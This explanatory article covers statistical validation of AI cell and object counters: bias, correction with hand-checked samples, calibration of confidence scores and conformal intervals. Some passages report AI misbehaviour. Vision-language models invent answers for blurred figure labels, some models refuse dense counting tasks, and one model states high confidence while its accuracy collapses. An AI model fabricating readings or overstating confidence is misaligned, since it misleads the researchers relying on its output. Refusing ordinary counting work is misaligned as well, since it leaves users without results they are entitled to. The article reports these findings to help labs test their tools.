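Correlation is the score that biologists quote most readily, but it is a poor measure of bias. A model that always reports exactly half the true number has a correlation of 1. Kunugitani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.997 between the network and the expert across their mice, yet about one in five of the network's marks was not a neuron by the expert's standard, and the network missed about one neuron in eight. The wide gap between control and treated animals partly explains the high correlation, because almost any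 counter that can tell the groups apart will correlate well. Comparisons between people have the same problem. The three observers of nerve fibres had an intraclass correlation of 0.95, and one pair still differed by 23%, even though this stricter measure also penalises constant differences.

The mean error, keeping plus and minus signs, measures bias. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel and bring it near zero, so it needs a measure of spread beside it, such as the mean absolute error. Kunugitani and colleagues also used a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two counts for each sample against their average. Ninety-five per cent of the differences should fall between the plot's two limits. For the mice, these limits were 1.1 and 29.4 cells, with the network higher, so the network counted on average about 15 more cells per mouse than the expert. They call this bias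 small, which is true for the control mice (6% of their 250 neurons) but less so for the treated mice (about 15% of 98).

More than 70 specialists in image analysis and related fields developed *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a framework that recommends choosing measures based on the properties of the problem instead of out of habit. In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (2025), Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein argue that poor validation is a major reason medical AI methods fail to reach the clinic.

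### Error against density

An accurate average error for a whole sample can still be useless, because a model's error usually depends on how many objects are in the image. The model from the 200-cell example, for instance, finds 85% of the real cells and marks 20 pieces of debris as cells in every field, so its count is 0.85 × the true number + 20.

| True cells | Real cells marked | Debris marked | Model's count | Error |
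|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | +20 |
| 40 | 34 | 20 | 54 | +14 |
| 200 | 170 | 20 | 190 | −10 |
| 400 | 340 | 20 | 360 | −40 |

Suppose a drug cuts the number of cells per field from 200 to 40, a fivefold drop. The model reports 190 and 54, a 3.5-fold drop, because the debris it counts as cells is a small part of the untreated count but more than a third of the treated one.

The usual scores would not reveal the problem here. In a checked sample with equal numbers of treated and untreated fields, the mean error is +2 cells on an average of 120, or less than 2%. The correlation between the model's counts and the true ones is exactly 1, because the model's count rises in a straight line with the true count. A plot of the error against the true count shows the problem clearly. The points lie on a line that starts at +20 for an empty field, crosses zero at about 133 cells and keeps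 falling. The starting value is the number of false marks per field, and the downward slope is the share of cells that the model misses.

Kunugitani and colleagues saw no trend in error with density in their mice and a slight one in the marmosets. The errors of general models tend to rise much more steeply with density. In *VisualOverload* (2025), a test on very dense scenes, some of this rise came from models that refused to count or replied that there were too many objects, which the test scored as zero. A lab should therefore look at the individual points before it fits a line, since a few zeros at the crowded end can look like a gradual decline.

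The main reason to stratify is that the plot only covers the densities in the sample. A lab that had checked only untreated fields would find that the model undercounts by 5%. It would then raise the treated count from 54 to 57, when the true number is 40.

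## Correcting the total with the checked sample

The lab that raised its treated count from 54 to 57 took its correction from images with five times as many cells. A checked sample can remove a large bias from a total, but every method relies on something being the same in the checked images and the rest.

### Purity over completeness

Multiplying the number of marks by purity gives the number of real objects the model found. Dividing by completeness then makes up for the ones it missed:

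true total = detections × purity ÷ completeness

For the 200-cell field, this gives 190 × 0.895 ÷ 0.85 = 200.

Purity divided by completeness equals the true count divided by the model's count, because the 170 correctly marked cells appear in both fractions and cancel. A lab that wants only a total therefore doesn't need to match marks to cells. It can divide the true total in its checked images by the model's total, here 200 ÷ 190 = 1.053, and multiply the model's later totals by that factor.

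Matching is still useful because it shows why the factor changes. In the treated field, completeness remains 85%, but purity has dropped from 89% to 63%. With the new purity, the formula gives the correct 40 cells instead of 57.

If the model makes about the same number of false marks in every image, it is better to subtract them:

true total = (detections − false marks) ÷ completeness

This gives (190 − 20) ÷ 0.85 = 200 for the untreated field and (54 − 20) ÷ 0.85 = 40 for the treated one. Particle physicists use the same form of correction for event counts. The correction fails if the amount of debris also changes, which is quite likely with a drug that kills cells. If the treated field had 35 pieces of debris instead of 20, the model would count 69 and the formula would give 58 instead of 40. The lab can only detect this error by checking treated images.

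### Correcting a proportion

Many studies want a share instead of a total, such as the percentage of cells that are dividing. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. It needs the share that the model reports, the model's completeness and its specificity, which is the share of negatives (here, cells that aren't dividing) that the model correctly leaves unflagged:

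true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (completeness + specificity − 1)

Calculating specificity requires a definite set of negatives. A classifier that sorts cells has one, but a detector that searches an image for cells doesn't, because the background has no definite number of non-cells.

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of dividing cells and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The table compares the two corrections in a tissue where 10% of cells are dividing and one where 1% are. The purity correction uses the purity measured in the first tissue.

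| True share | Reported share | Purity | Purity correction | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% | 3.3% | 1% |

Rogan–Gladen can handle a change in the mix of cells because it uses error rates for each kind of cell, and these needn't change with the mix. But its estimate is very sensitive to those rates when the target is rare. If the classifier actually flags 4% of the other cells in the second tissue, the formula gives 2.1%, twice the true share. If it flags 2%, the formula gives −0.1%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate is negative whenever the reported share is below the assumed false-positive rate.

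Labs rarely know specificity to within one percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. If the corrected share of similar pairs is only a few per cent, the true share could therefore be zero.

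The researchers replaced negative estimates with zero, which is common and sensible for a single result but introduces its own bias. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the corrected share was too high when the true share was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less, mostly because negative estimates were set to zero. The formula also can't recover anything when a model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI-agent conversations where an automatic checker reported no defects and people confirmed 23.

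Comparisons between two groups are easier if the error rates are the same in both, because the false positives cancel. The reported shares in the table differ by 7.8 points, which is the true difference of 9 multiplied by 0.87, the denominator of the formula. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) relies on equal error rates to compare molecules proposed by AI with an archive, and warns that a weak classifier can leave a corrected interval too wide to be informative. If the error rates differ between the groups, the correction can make the comparison less accurate, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows for an AI judge that scores successive versions of an agent. Correcting with error rates from the old version undoes the shrinkage of the difference between versions, but it also enlarges the effect of any change in the judge's error rates. For two versions of nearly equal quality, the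 result can be worse than no correction.

### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require completeness, purity or specificity. It uses only the model's average error. The lab averages the model's counts over all its images, then subtracts the average error on the checked sample:

corrected mean = average model count over all N images − average of (model count − true count) over n checked images

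The method works because a random sample of images has, on average, the same model error as the whole set. Any bias appears in both terms, so it cancels. If a model answers 1,000 for every image, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 1,000 minus the average of the hand counts. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the average of the hand counts, which is what the lab would have had without a model. A bad model can widen the error bar but can't shift the estimate in a consistent direction.

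The variance has one part for each term:

variance = (standard deviation of model counts)² ÷ N + (standard deviation of model errors)² ÷ n

A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 images, on which the model averages 54 cells with a standard deviation of 30. People count 200 more images, drawn at random from the same source. On these the model reads 4 too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected mean is 54 − 4 = 50. Its variance is 900 ÷ 10,000 + 100 ÷ 200 = 0.59, which gives an interval of ±1.5. If the true counts also have a standard deviation of 30, the lab has three options:

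| Method | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 images | 54.0 | ±0.6 |
| People alone, 200 images | about 50 | ±4.2 |
| Model corrected with the 200 images | 50.0 | ±1.5 |

The model alone gives the narrowest interval, 53.4 to 54.6, but that interval excludes the true value of 50. The corrected estimate is nearly three times as precise as the hand counts because the model's errors vary much less from image to image than the cell counts do. To reach ±1.5 by hand, people would have to count the cells in about 1,500 images.

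The interval applies to the average over the whole set. An interval for a single image needs other methods, and the correction of 4 may not hold for part of the data. In the 200-cell example, the model's counts are only 2 too high on average over equal numbers of untreated and treated fields. Subtracting 2 from each group's average gives 188 for untreated fields and 52 for treated ones, but the correct values are 200 and 40. Each group the lab wants to report therefore needs its own correction.

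#### Galaxies with spiral arms

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating the share of galaxies that have spiral arms. Volunteers in a project called Galaxy Zoo 2 had already labeled all 1,364,122 images in the data set. In each of 100 trials, the researchers kept the labels of a small random sample, hid the rest and had a computer-vision model classify every image.

The corrected intervals contained the share calculated from the full set of labels and were consistently much narrower than those from the visible labels alone. Treating the model's answers as true produced an interval that did not contain that share. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, the researchers needed 189 labels with the method and 449 without it. The reduction varied widely across their other examples. A study of protein structure needed 316 labels instead of 799, while one of gene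 activity needed 764 instead of 900.

The uncorrected interval missed the truth in every example they tried. These were models that scientists would plausibly use, including AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor.

The arithmetic for a simple average is much older than AI. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with proofs that hold for any model.

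Prediction-powered inference also works for proportions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. In the tissue with 10% dividing cells, 200 checked cells and 10,000 unchecked ones would give ±2.7 points with prediction-powered inference, ±3.1 with Rogan–Gladen and ±4.2 from the checked cells alone. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the checked sample comes from a population with a different proportion of dividing cells, because the average error used in prediction-powered inference depends on that proportion.

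### What breaks the correction

The proof covers any model, but it needs a random checked sample from the same population as the rest of the data. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this rule by making expensive houses in a set of house price data 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label. Every estimate was biased, including the one that used only the labels, and the bias generally grew with the imbalance. A lab does something similar if people check whichever images look clear enough to count. Comparing the checked and unchecked images for brightness, density and date can reveal an obvious imbalance but can't rule one out, so Song and colleagues advise relying on how the sample was drawn.

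A checked sample can also go out of date. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in 329,832 underwater images from 2014, using labelled images from 2013. The share of plankton relative to other debris had changed since 2013, so that year's average error no longer applied. They used a version of the method that allows for a change in the mix, and its interval contained the hand count. That version assumes that neither plankton nor debris changed in appearance between the two years' images. A new camera or stain could break this assumption, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say that handling more general shifts remains an open problem.

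Training or tuning the model on the checked images makes its errors on them look too small. Song and colleagues tested this with a model trained partly on the same 1,000 labels they then used for the correction. The resulting 90% intervals contained the true effect of income on house prices only 51% of the time, compared with 89% to 94% when they kept those labels out of training. A lab with too few labels to set some aside can use cross-fitting, which splits the labels into parts and corrects each part with a model trained on the others. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 labels in which cross-fitting raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 87% to 94%.

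The method also assumes the people's counts are correct. Suppose the true mean in the worked case is 50 but the people miss 10% of the cells. Their mean is then 45, the model seems to overcount by 9, and the corrected mean is 45 with an interval of about ±1.5. The calculation would not reveal the error. The "true" share in the galaxy example was likewise the volunteers' opinion.

A checked sample can easily miss rare, very large errors, which makes the interval unreliable. If a counter is off by 400 on one image in 500, two out of three samples of 200 images will contain no such image and give too narrow an interval. In the other samples, each bad image will move the correction by 2 per image. The estimate is still right on average over many samples, but the interval isn't reliable until the sample contains several of the rare errors.

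Song and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected estimate and the estimate from the hand counts alone. If the two differ by more than their error bars allow, the correction is probably faulty. They also warn against reading a narrow interval as evidence that the model is accurate.

### Giving the model less weight

Prediction-powered inference can give a wider interval than the hand counts alone. If the model's errors in the worked case had a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, the interval would be ±5.6, compared with ±4.2 from the hand counts.

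*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight λ:

corrected mean = average hand count + λ × (average model count on all images − average model count on checked images)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's counts. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the lab can choose the value that gives the smallest variance. That value is roughly the covariance of the model and true counts divided by the variance of the model's counts. In the worked case, the best λ for the good model is about 0.93, and the interval hardly changes. For the bad model it is about 0.11, and the interval narrows from ±5.6 to ±4.1.

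*PPI++* claimed that its intervals always improve on those from the hand counts alone. Mani and colleagues showed that this holds only for large samples, because the lab has to estimate λ from the same few hand counts. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the model and the truth must exceed 1 ÷ √(n − 2), or the weighted estimate is worse than using the hand counts alone. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 checked images and 0.07 with 200. A decent cell counter easily exceeds it, and the one in the worked case has a correlation of about 0.94. The problem matters more when the model is weak and the sample is very small, which is when a lab would most like the help. Mani and colleagues also found that estimating λ and the mean from the same hand counts tends to make intervals too narrow. They recommend splitting the checked images into two halves, estimating λ on one and the mean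 on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

### Choosing which images to check

With a uniform random sample, most of the checking goes to ordinary images. Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed in *Active Statistical Inference* to check more of the items with uncertain predictions. Each checked item must then be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, or hard cases would be overrepresented in the estimate.

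This saves labels only if the model's uncertainty tracks its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. An item the model is confidently wrong about is unlikely to be selected, so it gets a large weight when it is. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès address this by learning from the data how strongly to favour uncertain items. They used the method on tissue images to estimate how breast-cancer subtypes differ between demographic groups.

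For counting, the model's own count may be a better guide than its confidence, since crowded images usually have the largest errors. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, choose images with probability proportional to the model's count, so that an image with 100 marks is ten times as likely to come up as one with 10. People count the chosen images, and the estimate is

true total = model's total × average of (true count ÷ model count) over the chosen images

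In the worked case, the model's total is 540,000. If the ratios average 0.926, the true total is about 500,000.

Perez and colleagues needed this correction because the best detectors of bird roosts in weather radar have an average precision of only about 50%. In an earlier project, people had spent 184 hours screening nearly 64,000 detections from a dozen stations around the Great Lakes, and the US network has more than 140 stations. The screened data gave the true counts, so Perez and colleagues could test their method on them. They also tested it on satellite images of buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. In these tests, the method needed 9 to 12 times fewer labels than uniform sampling.

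An image where the model finds nothing has no chance of being selected, so the estimate will be too low if such images do contain objects. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count so that each image has some chance. That removes the bias but can add a lot of noise. If the lab adds 1, and one of 200 chosen images has 30 cells where the model found none, that image alone raises the estimated total by about 15%. If the detector often misses everything in an image, sampling the zero-count images as a separate group is safer.

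### How many images to check

The variance formula also gives the size of the checked sample. For a 95% interval of ±h,

n = (standard deviation of model errors)² ÷ [(h ÷ 1.96)² − (standard deviation of model counts)² ÷ N]

With the numbers from the worked case, the lab needs:

| Target interval | Checked images, with the model | Checked images, hand counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 45 | 385 |
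| ±2 | 106 | 865 |
| ±1.5 | 202 | 1,537 |
| ±1 | 588 | 3,458 |

Extra checks cannot bring the corrected estimate to ±0.5, because the variation among the 10,000 images alone contributes ±0.6. The model would have to count more images. A lab that wants only the total for one fixed set of images, and draws its checked sample from that set, can leave out this part of the variance.

To compare two conditions, the lab needs enough checked images in each. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 cells per image at the usual 5% significance level. The variances of the two means must then sum to at most (5 ÷ 2.8)², or about 3.2. With 10,000 images per condition and the same model, the lab needs 67 checked images in each condition, compared with about 565 if it used only hand counts.

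*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many labels a study needs. Using a model reduces the number by a fraction of about R², the square of the model's correlation with the truth, so a model with an R² of 0.5 halves the labels needed. The rule assumes a practically unlimited supply of unlabelled data. One example compared the shares of two types of pancreas cell, using a classifier with an R² of 0.98. The rule would cut 785 labels to about 16, but with only 500 unlabelled cells, the plan still needed 306. In simulations with 50 labels, the benefit of more unlabelled data levelled off at 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample.

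AI predictions save much less labelling work when the target is rare. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study of skin images in which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best model ranked a melanoma above a harmless lesion 83% of the time, but it reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. Its R² was below 0.05 because, with so many harmless lesions, false alarms outnumber the few real cases even when the false-alarm rate is small. The dividing-cell classifier's R² also falls, from about 0.66 when 10% of cells are dividing to 0.20 when 1% are, with identical error rates.

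To use any of these formulas, the lab must first estimate the spread of the model's errors, usually from a small pilot. With 30 pilot images, the true standard deviation could be about a third larger than the measured one, which would raise the required number of images by 80%, so planning for the high end is sensible. Chen, Guo and Li found their formulas least reliable with fewer than about 25 labels and with small samples of very skewed data. Cell counts are often very skewed.

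The formulas also assume that the checked images are independent, but images from the same slide are not. With 200 images from 10 slides, the lab may have closer to 10 independent checks than 200. The peer-review study had the same problem because its pairs of comments came from only 82 papers. The researchers used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly redrawn data. They redrew entire papers 10,000 times, along with the judge's error rates, and took the interval from the spread of the results. A lab can do the same with slides, redrawing each slide's checked and unchecked images together.

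## Testing confidence scores and error bars

The intervals in the last section came from people's counts. Many models also produce a measure of uncertainty, such as a score for each mark, a stated percentage or a range of possible values. A lab gets these for every image without extra work, but has to test them against known answers before relying on them.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector proposes candidates, places in the image that might hold an object, then gives each a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up for labelled objects and down for everything else, so a higher score usually means a likelier object. But this process doesn't ensure that nine out of ten candidates scored 0.9 are correct on a lab's own images. Modern networks are typically overconfident, as Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy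 Prediction*. One reason is that training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even after the network classifies its training images correctly.

To test the scores, a lab sorts the candidates in its checked sample into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its candidates that are real. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a detector proposes 1,000 candidates:

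| Score | Candidates | Average score | Real objects | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 400 | 0.10 | 16 | 4% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 150 | 0.60 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 250 | 0.90 | 200 | 80% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the two, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the candidates:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.119

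A calibrated model has an ECE of 0, but a low ECE can mislead. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that detectors often propose thousands of candidates with scores near zero. If this detector proposed 9,000 more, all correctly scored at about zero, its ECE would drop to 0.012 with no improvement in its other scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that the threshold that minimises this kind of error is near 1.0, which discards almost every detection.

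Confidence scores also depend on whose labels the model learned from. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark healthy organoids, small clumps of tumour tissue grown in a dish. One expert marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. Twenty networks trained on a random mix of both experts' labels had an ECE of 0.15. A second set, with ten networks trained on each expert's labels, had an ECE of 0.08 and was about as accurate. Objects that only one expert would have marked got lower average scores from the second set, because only half the networks found them. The test used only 20 images.

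### Rescaling the scores

A lab can often repair bad scores without retraining the model. The simplest repair replaces each score with the share of detections in its bin that are real objects, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.

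Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by one adjustable number, T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. With only one number to fit, the method needs few checked images, but it can't fix every pattern of error. For example, it can't repair the scores in the table, because the score of 0.6 has to become 0.4 and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5.

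None of these methods makes the model better at telling cells from debris, because they never reverse the order of two scores. The lab has to test the rescaling on images it didn't use for the fit.

Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E*, did both steps for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a galaxy behind them into arcs or rings. About one in 2,000 of their roughly one million images showed a lens. For each of eight networks, they fitted isotonic regression to half of the images and tested it on the other half. The probabilities matched the actual share of lenses, both in groups of images where lenses were very rare and in groups where they were fairly common. The weaker networks' probabilities never rose very high because even their top-scoring images rarely showed lenses. Combining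 the calibrated probabilities worked much better than averaging the raw scores.

Holloway and colleagues treated a system as a lens if experts had graded it a confident or likely one, and everything else as a non-lens, including images that no expert had inspected. A companion analysis suggests that the search found only about 65% of such lenses. Adding up the probabilities would therefore give roughly the number of lenses the experts found, which is about a third too low.

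### Counting by adding probabilities

Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 candidates a 30% chance of being real, and these probabilities are correct. Counting candidates above a threshold of 0.5 gives 0, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 1,000. Adding the probabilities gives 300, the expected number of real objects. If the candidates are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so the true number should usually fall between 272 and 328. This gives the total to within about 10% without identifying which candidates are real.

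The detector in the table shows the same effect with mixed scores. It has 316 real objects among its candidates:

| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, threshold of 0.5 | 400 |
| Raw scores, added | 435 |
| Rescaled scores, threshold of 0.5 | 250 |
| Rescaled scores, added | 316 |

The last count is exact only because the rescaling came from these same images. In the third count, the probabilities are right, but the threshold still drops 116 real objects and keeps only 50 false ones. *NumBench* (2026), which tests how well image generators draw a requested number of objects, adds up detection scores for a similar reason. A fixed threshold treats a detection scored at 0.51 as fully present and one at 0.49 as absent. Crowding can also lower a detector's scores, which makes a fixed threshold undercount.

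The range of 272 to 328 is too narrow if the candidates share an error. For example, a faint stain on one slide may lower the scores of all its cells, and those errors don't average out.

A change in the mix of objects causes a larger problem. Suppose a candidate of a certain appearance has a 30% chance of being a dividing cell in tissue where 10% of candidates are dividing. In tissue where only 1% are, the odds for a candidate that looks the same are 11 times lower, which gives it about a 4% chance. A thousand such candidates would contain about 38 dividing cells, but their scores would still add up to 300. Moreo describes two ways to deal with this. One applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the summed probabilities. The other estimates the new proportion, adjusts the scores to match, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Both assume that neither dividing cells nor other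 cells have changed in appearance.

Moreo also proves that a perfect method for calibrating scores on the new data would give the correct proportion, and vice versa. A lab without labels from the new condition therefore can't assume that recalibration is easier than counting.

#### Objects that were never candidates

The sum covers only objects that the detector proposed. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is empty. Detection software also commonly deletes low-scoring candidates and boxes that overlap a stronger one before the user sees the list, which can remove real cells where cells are crowded. The lab therefore has to measure what fraction of the real objects the list contains and divide the sum by that fraction. If the list contains 85% of the real objects, a sum of 300 becomes 353.

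A detector can find a smaller share of the objects while its confidence scores stay accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of street-scene detectors. In one, a detector used on images from a different data set erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, isotonic regression improved the scores on foggy images, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In a microscope image with a fainter stain, every mark the detector still made could have the right probability while the sum of those probabilities fell well below the true count.

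### Stated confidence, repeats and refusals

Someone who asks a vision-language model for a count can also ask how sure it is. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this kind of stated confidence by asking the model to pick the right dish for a food photograph from four options. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 image conditions, but its accuracy fell from 99% on clean photographs to 22% on the darkest ones, which is no better than guessing.

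Rescaling the confidence scores with a temperature fitted on clean photographs worsened calibration on the darkest ones, increasing the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76. The model was underconfident on the clean photographs, so the fitted temperature raised its scores.

Ferdous also read the probability that the model assigned to each piece of its answer. This separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence, except on the darkest photographs. Each condition had only 100 photographs, though, and the good separation on the clean set depends on a single wrong answer. The conditions with 7 to 13 mistakes are more convincing. In those, a right answer had the higher internal probability in more than nine of ten comparisons with a wrong one.

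Internal probabilities may work less well for counting. If a model tallies objects row by row and then adds up the rows, the probability of its final number may reflect only the addition, and so stay the same even if the model missed a cell in row three. Users of closed models often can't see these probabilities.

Training a model to state more accurate confidence scores doesn't necessarily make those scores depend on its reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state one confidence score for what they see and another for their reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how changing parts of a model's written reasoning affects these scores. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64 to 73% of cases before VL-Calibration training, and in 70 to 79% after it.

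Asking a model the same question repeatedly, as Jia and colleagues did in their tagging tests, can reveal scatter in its answers but not bias. Often it can't reveal scatter either, because many tests run models at a "temperature" of 0 (unrelated to the T above). At this setting the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so repeated answers are almost guaranteed to agree.

#### Blurred labels

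In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse to read a figure label that is too blurred to make out, as a careful reader would. Their benchmark, SciFigBench, contains 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. For one test, they blurred a label that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure, then asked the models about it.

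| Model | Admitted it couldn't read the label | Correct on counting questions, unblurred figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, including a few where it must also have flagged the problem. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category not in the figure. Across the eight models, only 5 to 14% of such guesses were right.

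GPT-5.2 also wrote the best descriptions of clean figures, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so skill at reading figures was a poor guide to whether a model would report unreadable ones. The type of request also mattered. When asked only to describe the figure, GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable part 23% of the time. Oamen and colleagues suggest that a direct question puts pressure on the model to answer. Both models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently. A lab can test this by blurring some of its own images or blanking out part of a field, then asking for the count as usual.

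### An interval for one image

Conformal prediction turns a checked sample into an error bar for a single new image. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works even with a model that gives no confidence scores. Suppose a lab has 99 checked images that it didn't use for training or tuning, and wants a 90% interval.

1. Run the model on the 99 images and write down the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
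2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. Say it is 9 cells.
4. For a new image, report the model's count plus or minus 9. A count of 54 gives an interval of 45 to 63.

The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the checked ones, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) gives the general form, k ÷ (n + 1) for the k-th smallest of n errors. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but a bad model gets a wide interval. For a 95% interval, a lab needs at least 19 checked images, and with exactly 19 the interval uses the largest error.

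The guarantee holds on average over images and over possible checked samples. With a single sample of 99, the true coverage (how often the interval contains the true count) typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

Averaging over images matters more because it can hide frequent errors on one kind of image. Suppose 90% of a lab's images are sparse and 10% are crowded. An interval of ±9 might contain the true count for 98% of the sparse images but only 18% of the crowded ones. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, which matches the stated level, but the interval misses the true count in 82% of the crowded images. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same problem in election forecasting, where a model trained mostly on urban counties can give intervals that miss too often in rural ones.

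One remedy is to make the interval grow with the count. The lab divides each error by the model's count in step 1 and multiplies back in step 4. If the 90th value is 0.15, a count of 20 gets ±3 and a count of 400 gets ±60. The lab also needs a minimum width, or a count of zero would get an interval of zero width. This usually helps, though the guarantee still holds only on average. A safer method is to sort images into sparse and crowded groups by the model's count and run the four steps separately for each, with enough checked images in both.

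The same idea can be used to set a detector's threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) chooses the threshold so that, with a stated probability, the detector keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects in the image. That gives an upper limit on the count but doesn't guarantee that the boxes are on the objects, since boxes on debris can make up for missed cells.

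The first step of the argument fails for a new microscope, stain or cell type, because the new image's error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. In *Conformal prediction for uncertainties in nucleon-nucleon scattering* (2025), 95% intervals covered 94.5% of cases in one test and 95.0% in another, but the guarantee can fail when the checked and new data differ in kind. When this happens, the reported interval is still ±9, and only new checked images can show that it should be ±30.

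### Networks that output a whole distribution

Physicists and astronomers often want to know a quantity they can't count or see directly, such as the mass of a black hole. Simulation-based inference trains a network to estimate it. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with a thrown ball. A simulator picks a throwing angle, adds wind and noise, and computes where the ball lands. After many such runs, a network learns to infer the angle from the distance. Given a landing point 13 metres away, it returns a probability distribution over angles, called the posterior, which has two peaks because a low throw and a high one can both land there.

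The error bar comes from the network itself, so it needs its own test. Researchers simulate data with known true values, use the network to compute a 68% region for each dataset, and count how often the region contains the true values. A calibrated network's regions contain them about 68% of the time. If the figure is 50%, the network is overconfident.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran this test on the main methods of the time in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. They used seven problems, including colliding black holes, streams of stars and the spread of an infection, with about 1,000 to 131,000 training simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with small training sets, but large ones didn't always prevent it.

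Hermans and colleagues argue that a region that is too small does much more harm than one that is too large, because it can rule out the right value and mislead later research. A region that is too large only fails to rule out some wrong values. Averaging the distributions from five separately trained networks consistently gave better coverage than a single network, though some averages were still overconfident. A lab can also adjust the regions after training, for example by reporting a network's 99% regions as 95% regions if they contain the truth 95% of the time.

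#### What later tests add

A network that always returns the range of values the researchers started with, whatever the data, is useless but passes the coverage test perfectly. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much the network learned from the data.

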